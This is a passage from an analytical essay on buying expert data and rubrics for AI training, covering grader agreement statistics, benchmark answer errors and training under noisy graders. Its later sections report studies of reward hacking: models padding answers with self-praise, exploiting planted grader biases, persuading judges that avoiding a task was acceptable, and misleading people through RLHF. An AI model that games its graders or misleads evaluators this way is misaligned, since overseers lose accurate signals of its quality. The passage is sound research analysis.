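Anthropic's chief science officer appears at first to support Greenblatt. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development according to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

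But that comparison is between algorithmic progress and training compute, with no separate category for data. Any benefit from better data would have to count as algorithmic progress, so Kaplan's statement is not evidence that expert data matters little.

The same ambiguity affects outside estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* divides capability gains between training compute and better software, and finds that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level. A rubric that made training more effective would raise the software figure. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of what such estimates call algorithmic progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms but lists spending on data separately. The two kinds of estimate aren't comparable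 because they categorize expert data differently.

According to Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, at about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come after pretraining, when developers use rubrics and training environments. But experts weren't responsible for all of it. *Feeding the machine* describes o1 as learning from maths and coding problems together with a few worked examples of human reasoning, and programs can check the answers to many such problems.

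### Whether the gains of 2026 support Patel

Anthropic's models improved rapidly in 2026. On the same index, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4, and an unreleased model reached 186.3 in November. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 140.5 in February 2025.

These gains don't show that the models learn like people. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心. A model trained on enough different tasks could score well on an index of many benchmarks while still learning each skill inefficiently. A better test would use tasks for which no developer had bought data, such as learning a company's unusual software during a first week at work. Benchmark scores can't provide this test because developers don't publish which data they bought.

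The gains do count against Patel's further claim that powerful AI can't be close while models need so much training on separate skills. Models may be speeding up AI research without having learned to learn as people do. The evaluation group METR studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work to be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the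 redacted evidence.

The acceleration may have another explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the gains are weaker evidence that AI is automating research and fit better with Patel's view that developers make progress by training on more and better tasks.

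In December 2025, Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. In November 2026, he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks that weak learning makes current models less productive, but this view now gives sceptics much less support than it seemed to before.

Forethought gives a reason why the diagnosis could be right and the forecast wrong. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Similarly, today's models may transfer skills poorly and still help researchers find a learning method that works across many fields. Forethought expects shortages of data to slow such progress without stopping it. A narrow generalization radius therefore gives developers a good reason to buy more data in 2026, but it is weak evidence about how long they will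 need it.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings differ more clearly in what they predict about the data itself. A developer may also buy for different reasons in different fields, such as finer grades in software and basic coverage in law. The competition column below uses the weaker claim that developers prefer reliable scores but buy without waiting for proof.

| Question | Competition | Reliability | Coverage |
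|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable are experts? | Possibly poor on close comparisons, and often unmeasured when developers buy | Clearly better than laypeople, including on close comparisons | Good enough to tell acceptable work from failures, but possibly poor on close comparisons |
| What does training on their grades do? | Raises scores and visible quality, with real quality lagging behind | Improves real quality, and more so with better judges | Brings large gains on the tasks covered and small gains elsewhere |
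| What do buyers do about bad data? | Keep buying while visible results improve | Test for errors and pay more for accurate suppliers | Reject broken or repetitive tasks, tolerate some noise and keep adding fields |

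## How reliable expert judgments are

Developers rarely publish how often their annotators agree, but several public benchmarks have had two or more experts grade the same work. Agreement ranges from nearly 80 percent among physicians to very little among psychiatrists, partly because the benchmarks use statistics that measure different things.

### What the statistics measure

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two judges reach the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two doctors who each approve 90 percent of answers without reading them will agree on 82 percent of cases (0.9² + 0.1²).

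Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance given how often each judge uses each verdict, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two careless doctors have a kappa of 0. In its basic form, kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Kappa is also unstable when almost every answer gets the same verdict, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to 0.

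For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that reflects differences between the outputs:

ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_judges + V_error)

V_judges is the variance from some judges being stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. The ICC also depends on which outputs the judges see. Suppose the judges are equally strict and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judges rate outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the ICC is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A panel that reliably separates good answers from bad ones may therefore be of little use for ranking the good ones.

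Test–retest consistency is how often a judge gives an output the same rating when judging it again later. It exposes carelessness and passing moods, but a judge who makes the same mistake every time will score perfectly.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. Suppose one of two answers is right, and two judges each pick it independently with probability p. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so if they agree 71 percent of the time and do better than chance, each is right about 82 percent of the time. But if both learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on the wrong answer, and all four measures will count that agreement as reliability.

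### Physicians grading medical answers

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 HealthBench verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Each case had at least two judges, and nearly all had exactly two. The judges disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

Much of the physicians' roughly 78 percent agreement would be expected by chance. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree in 65 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36. OpenAI's own figures, 55 to 75 percent, are probably lower because they give equal weight to criteria met and not met. The physicians also had a fairly easy task, since they applied only the 34 criteria on which doctors had already agreed strongly.

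Removing a few bad graders would hardly have helped. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. A group like this had almost nobody to remove, though Edwin Chen says that Surge finds the best people and removes bad ones. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when physicians graded cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

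Missing information caused much more disagreement than medical uncertainty did. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out important context. They disagreed in 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain.

Missing information could matter in practice, although Borgohain and Mariathas play down its effect because it explains only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement. If doctors had disagreed as rarely on the cases with missing information as on the others, disagreement in this part of the data would have fallen from about 19 percent to 13 percent. That assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but adding a patient's age or medication to a question is cheap to try, and much cheaper than hiring another doctor.

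Physicians disagreed more often about close cases. They split only 1.9 percent of the time over answers that almost always passed. Part of this difference is automatic, because an answer that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement, but a smaller effect remained after a correction. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians also agree about clearly bad answers. Their evidence for this is weaker, because their lowest group includes every answer with a pass rate below half, and physicians split over those answers 38.5 percent of the time.

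*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two separate groups of physicians on 5,750 responses and also found substantial but uneven agreement. Physicians often disagreed about responses that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. One doctor may consider such an answer adequate and another a failure, so failures are not always as easy to catch as the example of a tenfold dosing error suggests.

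### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of professional judgment that developers use in preference training. Professional graders compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, by models and by human professionals, and said which they preferred. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two graders of the same pair agreed 70.8 percent of the time.

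This figure isn't corrected for chance, and it includes half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked wins and losses at random would score 50 percent, or 56 percent if they chose win, loss and tie equally often. Correcting 70.8 percent for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.42 or 0.34, depending on which baseline is right. So professionals with an hour for each decision agreed about as well as the HealthBench physicians did.

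The correction also makes OpenAI's automated grader look worse. Before the correction, the grader agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. After it, the grader's agreement is between a quarter and a third lower than theirs.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell from a professional's. Chance also contributes to this pattern, because if graders prefer the human's work 80 percent of the time, random choices at that rate would agree in 68 percent of cases. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that judging gets harder as models approach the expert's level. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6 percent of comparisons, and models have improved greatly since.

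### Psychiatrists rating chatbots

The worst results come from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

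The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explains the limits of what an AI can offer) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Across all factors the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variance in scores reflected differences between responses.

One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. In an interview, Rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help.

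Jafari and colleagues emphasise that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92 percent of all responses, so this mostly shows that C was strict, not that the two had opposite preferences. The difference matters for training because strictness lowers the ICC that Jafari and colleagues use but doesn't affect preference comparisons, where a harsh judge and a lenient one can still choose the same reply from every pair. The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had compared responses instead of scoring them, though this would have helped less on boundaries, where C saw little difference between the responses.

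The low agreement about harm is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the scales for severity and likelihood of harm in two incompatible ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. C's average scores on these scales were 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 was the best score, C thought nearly all the responses were safe, and the ICCs of 0.186 and 0.161 may partly reflect how little the responses differed.

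The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicidal thoughts than about those on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points. The difference is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small. It shows that trained specialists with shared instructions can disagree badly about safety, but three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common such disagreement is.

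None of these studies had specialists and crowd workers judge the same outputs, so they can't show how much reliability a developer gains by paying $90 an hour instead of $20. That is the evidence most needed to justify paying for reliability. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work by Gordon and colleagues suggesting that experts often fail to resolve disagreements among crowd workers and add more sophisticated ones of their own.

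### Asking the same person twice

Two experts may disagree because they hold different views, or because each would have judged differently on another day. The only way to tell which is to have the same expert judge the same output again. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the psychiatrists judged the same output twice.

The best evidence about specialists comes from pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Another study found 48 percent concordance among pathologists on such cases. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

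Non-specialists can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies. It compared pairs of nearly identical prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, but over the whole dataset only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent.

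The method probably exaggerates the problem, because it matches prompts but not replies, and people who give different scores to different replies aren't being inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the set to 44 cases with the same person, prompt, reply and model. One annotator scored the same polite answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54. These inconsistencies are real, but the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their differing scores. Eighteen of the cases also involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, about which few people have strong preferences.

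PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, gives a better estimate. It contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

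Discarding inconsistent annotators to reduce noise also changes the results. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a test of consistency may just select the harshest annotators.

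### When the expert's answer is wrong

Audits of exam questions come closer to measuring accuracy, because an auditor can compare an expert's answer with published research or a new calculation. The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists and checked by reviewers with graduate degrees.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, found that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18 percent.

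*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts and several models checked each question, and two independent teams proposed repairs where necessary. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

Some revisions corrected only notation, and many uncertain questions may be fine, so nearly three quarters is probably an overestimate of the share of questions that were wrong. Eight models' results on the revised exam give a better idea. Their accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly 18 to 33 percent of the exam, which fits the other two estimates. The true figure may be lower,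 since models' answers helped the auditors find errors and may have influenced the corrections.

Rushed review causes some of these errors, and so does the way such questions are chosen. The exam included only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will almost always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the model solves 80 percent of the other 950. It fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21 percent of the included questions are faulty. If the model improves and solves 95 percent of the sound questions, it fails only about 48 of them, and more than half of the included questions are faulty, even though the experts made no more mistakes.

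The same arithmetic applies to the "stumpers" that developers order for training. The better the model, the more likely it is that its apparent failure on a task is the expert's mistake. A developer that pays for difficult tasks therefore gains little unless it also pays to have them checked.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions meant to be too hard for five AI models. These experts were working near the limit of what they could check alone. They had to write out a solution to every question they submitted, and in several cases this revealed a mistake. The models' responses helped them find more mistakes, and many revised their questions and sometimes their answers. They also read one another's questions and corrected further errors, some of them major.

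### What more judges can fix

If judges make independent mistakes, hiring more of them works well. Suppose each of five judges is right 70 percent of the time. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

so a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time.

But specialists often have similar training and read the same textbooks, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges reduce the error in an average score only as much as

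n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7. A hundred count as less than 3.3, and no number of judges can count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Going from three judges to ten more than triples the bill but raises the effective number only from 1.9 to 2.7.

To find ρ, a developer needs an outside check on its judges, such as a laboratory result, a court's decision or a computer-verified proof. Measuring how well the judges agree isn't enough, because judges who make the same mistake also agree. Using judges with different backgrounds may also help. A pharmacist reviewing a doctor's answers will probably make different mistakes than a second doctor would.

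The same problem affects the usual way of predicting how much averaging will help. If one judge has an ICC of r, the average of k equally good judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the three psychiatrists, r was 0.269, which gives their average a reliability of 0.525. To reach 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent, a developer would need nine psychiatrists for the overall scores and 32 for boundaries. This formula treats whatever the judges share as truth, while the formula with ρ concerns the errors they share. A panel of 32 psychiatrists would give a precise estimate of what psychiatrists think on average, but that average could still be wrong.

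Changing the question judges are asked may be a cheaper way to improve reliability than adding judges. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared an automated grader's assessments of health advice when it used general principles and when it used a structured set of yes-or-no criteria. With the yes-or-no criteria, the ICC between the grader and a panel of six experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876, and kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. These figures measure how well the grader matched the experts, not how well the experts agreed with one another, but the grader could hardly have matched them so closely if the panel's ratings had been mostly noise.

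### Why finer distinctions cost more

The number of ratings needed to tell two outputs apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Suppose the random error in one rating has a standard deviation σ, and the true gap in quality is δ. A developer that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

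independent ratings of each output. If σ is 1 and the gap is 1, this comes to about 16. For a gap of 0.5 it is about 63, and for a gap of 0.25 about 251.

If a specialist earns $90 an hour and spends ten minutes on each rating, a rating costs $15. Detecting a gap of 0.5 between two outputs then costs about $1,900, and detecting a gap of 0.25 costs about $7,500, because halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed.

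The more evenly experts are split, the more votes a developer needs to identify the majority view. Suppose 95% of doctors prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. Nine votes are then enough. If the doctors split 55% to 45% over two sound answers, the developer needs about 780 votes to reach the same level of confidence.

A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of prompts, so a developer doesn't have to establish which answer is better in every pair. If doctors slightly prefer answers that state the dose early, one noisy vote on each of many prompts can reveal this, even if no single prompt gets a clear verdict. Random noise therefore makes fine-grained data expensive but not worthless. However, pooling votes works only for patterns that recur, so it won't help much with a subtle point that arises in a single legal case.

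### When disagreement isn't error

All these calculations assume that a right answer exists and that the judges are trying to find it. Jafari and colleagues dispute this for mental health. In their interviews, one psychiatrist cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the user would go on to seek help, and a third rater about cultural context. Jafari and colleagues consider all three approaches legitimate and doubt that longer training would lead the raters to agree without simply making them conform.

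The interviews make this plausible, but people can give coherent reasons afterwards for judgments they made hastily. Retesting the psychiatrists a month later would help settle the matter. If each repeated their own scores, the differences would reflect stable views, and if not, much of the disagreement would be noise. Rater C's scores for boundaries already look like a stable view, since 332 identical ratings with a clear explanation are unlikely to be chance. The scores for empathy or correctness could reflect both stable views and noise.

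HealthBench gives less support to the idea that experts disagree because several views are reasonable. If that were the main reason doctors disagreed, they should have disagreed more often where the medicine was uncertain, and they didn't. This kind of disagreement is probably more common on questions about how an AI should behave than on clinical questions.

A single reward score handles such differences badly. If 60 percent of psychiatrists prefer one style of reply, a model that maximises its score will give every user that style. Averaging ratings also gives raters unequal influence. Rater C's 2s lower nearly every response by the same amount, so the other two psychiatrists determine how those responses rank, and C affects the ranking only of the few responses C scored differently.

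*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much is lost when only one reply to each prompt is treated as the target. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether replies were acceptable, with three replies to each of 107 prompts and three people judging each reply. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two replies won majority approval, so keeping only the most popular reply would have discarded another that most judges accepted.

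That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The participants accepted 65 percent of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, at least two replies would have won a majority in about 80 percent of prompts, which is almost exactly what Chua and colleagues observed. The result could therefore come from people who carefully judged several replies acceptable or from people who approve of most things they read.

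The example of Malaysia's independence is more convincing. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so people from different regions may reasonably give different dates. A preference comparison between the two dates would make the annotator pick one. The better reply gives both dates and explains the difference, but an annotator can't choose it unless the model has written it.

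Some disagreements between experts can't be resolved by including both views. A chatbot can't, for example, both remind users in every reply that it is an AI and leave the reminder out. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they begin, and that developers keep the ratings for each approach separate. A company that runs a crisis line could then follow the psychiatrists whose approach suits that service. The choice is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who doesn't know whether the next user is in danger or merely curious. Hiring more psychiatrists would show the developer more precisely how the profession is divided, but the developer would still have to choose a policy.

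## What training on expert grades does to models

Training can to some extent use the sound part of experts' grades and ignore the rest, which makes disagreement among experts matter less. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models improved a great deal under graders that made many mistakes, but others learned to exploit mistakes that were rare when training began. The outcome depends mostly on whether a model can cause the grader's mistakes.

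### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a grader marks a model's answers right or wrong, accepts a fraction a of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction b of the right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the average reward for being right is higher by

1 − a − b

If graders reject 20 percent of right answers and accept 20 percent of wrong ones, the difference between the two acceptance rates is 0.6, and training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with error-free grades. If the difference is 0, the model can't learn anything from the grades, and if it is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

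*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the formula fits many results on random errors. In one experiment it cites, researchers reversed the grades on 40 percent of questions, yet the small open model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent when trained on correct grades. But Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30 percent of grades reversed, where the formula predicts slower learning.

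Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. As an invented example, suppose a grader gives 0.3 extra points to any answer containing self-praise, 1 answer in 100 contains it at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a type of answer by e raised to the power of its extra score. Half of all answers will contain self-praise after about 15 rounds, and 99 percent after about 31. An audit before training would have found the mistake in 1 answer in 100. If the grader had added or subtracted 0.3 points at random, the errors would have largely cancelled out.

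Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both effects in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by corrupting a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, by Gupta and Joshi's account. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. The model usually still did the sum properly after writing "Certainly!", but "python" led it to write code it couldn't run and then give an arbitrary number. The damage therefore depended on the behaviour that came with the word, and a low error rate at the start did not prevent it.

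### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Automatic tests graded the programs, and the researchers reversed all of a task's grades in a chosen share of cases. Training on correct grades raised the model's average score from 0.487 to 0.890. With 20 percent of cases reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of 0.890. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and a loss of 2.9 points would be about 7 percent of the gain from training.

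Errors made separately on each program did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at an error rate of 10 percent. When a small language model replaced the tests as the grader, the best score fell to 0.704; with a larger model, it was 0.871. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

All three researchers work at Handshake, which has a commercial interest in showing that imperfect grades are good enough. More importantly, they drew new random errors each time the model attempted a task, whereas a wrong criterion in an expert's rubric is wrong every time. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhu and Kang that used fixed errors, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. If training data has about as many errors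 as Humanity's Last Exam, the loss may be only a few points, at least in maths.

There doesn't seem to be one safe error rate. In another comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, graders with 81 percent accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while those with at least 92 percent improved it. But they also cite a checklist grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models and still produced better models. A grader's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to how well it will train a model, because training changes the answers it grades.

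### Over-optimisation and misleading answers

The classic demonstration of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. It labelled the comparisons on which they trained other reward models, and they then optimised a language model against those. The score used for optimisation kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. When they simply selected the best of many replies, the gain in the stand-in's score followed

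d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected replies are from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance.

*RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that later researchers tried to postpone the peak by combining several reward models. It also describes a newer remedy for rubrics, which randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the list the model trains against keeps changing.

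A stronger judge may not be enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and his co-authors' experiment with newer models. Judges that scored replies immediately produced the same rise and fall in scores. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored very well with the stand-in judge, but they had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was appropriate. The replies also fooled a different judge, and a small Llama model won about 90 percent of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark. Because the same trick can work on two automated judges, their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

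Models can mislead people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Professionals with an hour per answer might catch more errors, but they might also have their own blind spots. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

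### Gains from rubrics

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) provides the clearest comparison between rubrics and a simpler score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt with the help of a reference answer. In the baseline, the same automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline, in relative terms, by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

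The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is arguably the stronger evidence, because exploiting a grader is of little help there. HealthBench's physicians had no part in writing the training rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the grader both in training and in the HealthBench test. A model that had learned to exploit this grader could have done well in both.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a model, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8 percent and training on the model's gave 35.9 percent, both well above the 23.9 percent from training on the simple 1-to-10 score. When the model wrote its rubrics without reference answers, the result fell to 32.0 percent. Much of the value of expertise may therefore lie in the reference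 answers. If so, a developer could pay doctors to write good answers and have a model write the rubrics.

Surge reports gains from rubrics that specialists wrote themselves. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks such as scheduling and business writing, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On similar tasks kept out of training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, about level with a model about 60 times larger that had not had this training. Its scores also rose on two benchmarks from other organisations, from 28.2 to 36.6 percent on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 percent on MultiChallenge. Many of those tests involve long conversations, although every training task was a single request.

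In its other experiment, Surge trained the much larger GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft, a simulated company. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unseen tasks the model solved rose from 25.4 percent to 36.8 percent. The model also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use.

These results show that training on specialists' rubrics can teach skills that carry over to other tests, which counts against the strictest version of the coverage reading. They don't show that the specialists were necessary, because each experiment compared the trained model with the same model before training. The instruction-following result also comes from a single run, and Surge sells this kind of data.

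Surge's specialists took unusual care over the automated grader. For each criterion, the specialist who wrote it graded an answer by hand and checked that the grader agreed, then edited the answer so that the verdict should change and checked again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation, so the specialist had to define alliteration more narrowly. This kind of testing may explain part of the gain, and a developer could apply it to rubrics from any source.

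### Gaming the grader

Even with a sensible rubric, a model can learn to exploit the grader that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models served as a reference panel. At regular intervals, the team measured how many of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

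With the weak grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end and reached 0.316.

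Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36 percent of cases), only implied what was required (35 percent), or made a related point instead of the required one (29 percent). PRBench's rule that each criterion must cover a single point should reduce the first kind of mistake.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests shared error more directly by planting known biases in a grader, using bonuses for features such as self-praise, certain words or a particular tone. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score to 36.1. With the bonuses for words and tone, the score rose only to 44.4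 and 43.2, so a biased grader can remove most of the benefit of training without making the model worse overall.

The model began to exploit six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature. This is worrying for expert grading because, if good medical answers are usually confident, a grader's excessive liking for confidence may be among the first biases a model exploits.

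Self-praise also appears without anyone planting a bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The grader sometimes gave these answers high scores.

### Gaming the rubric

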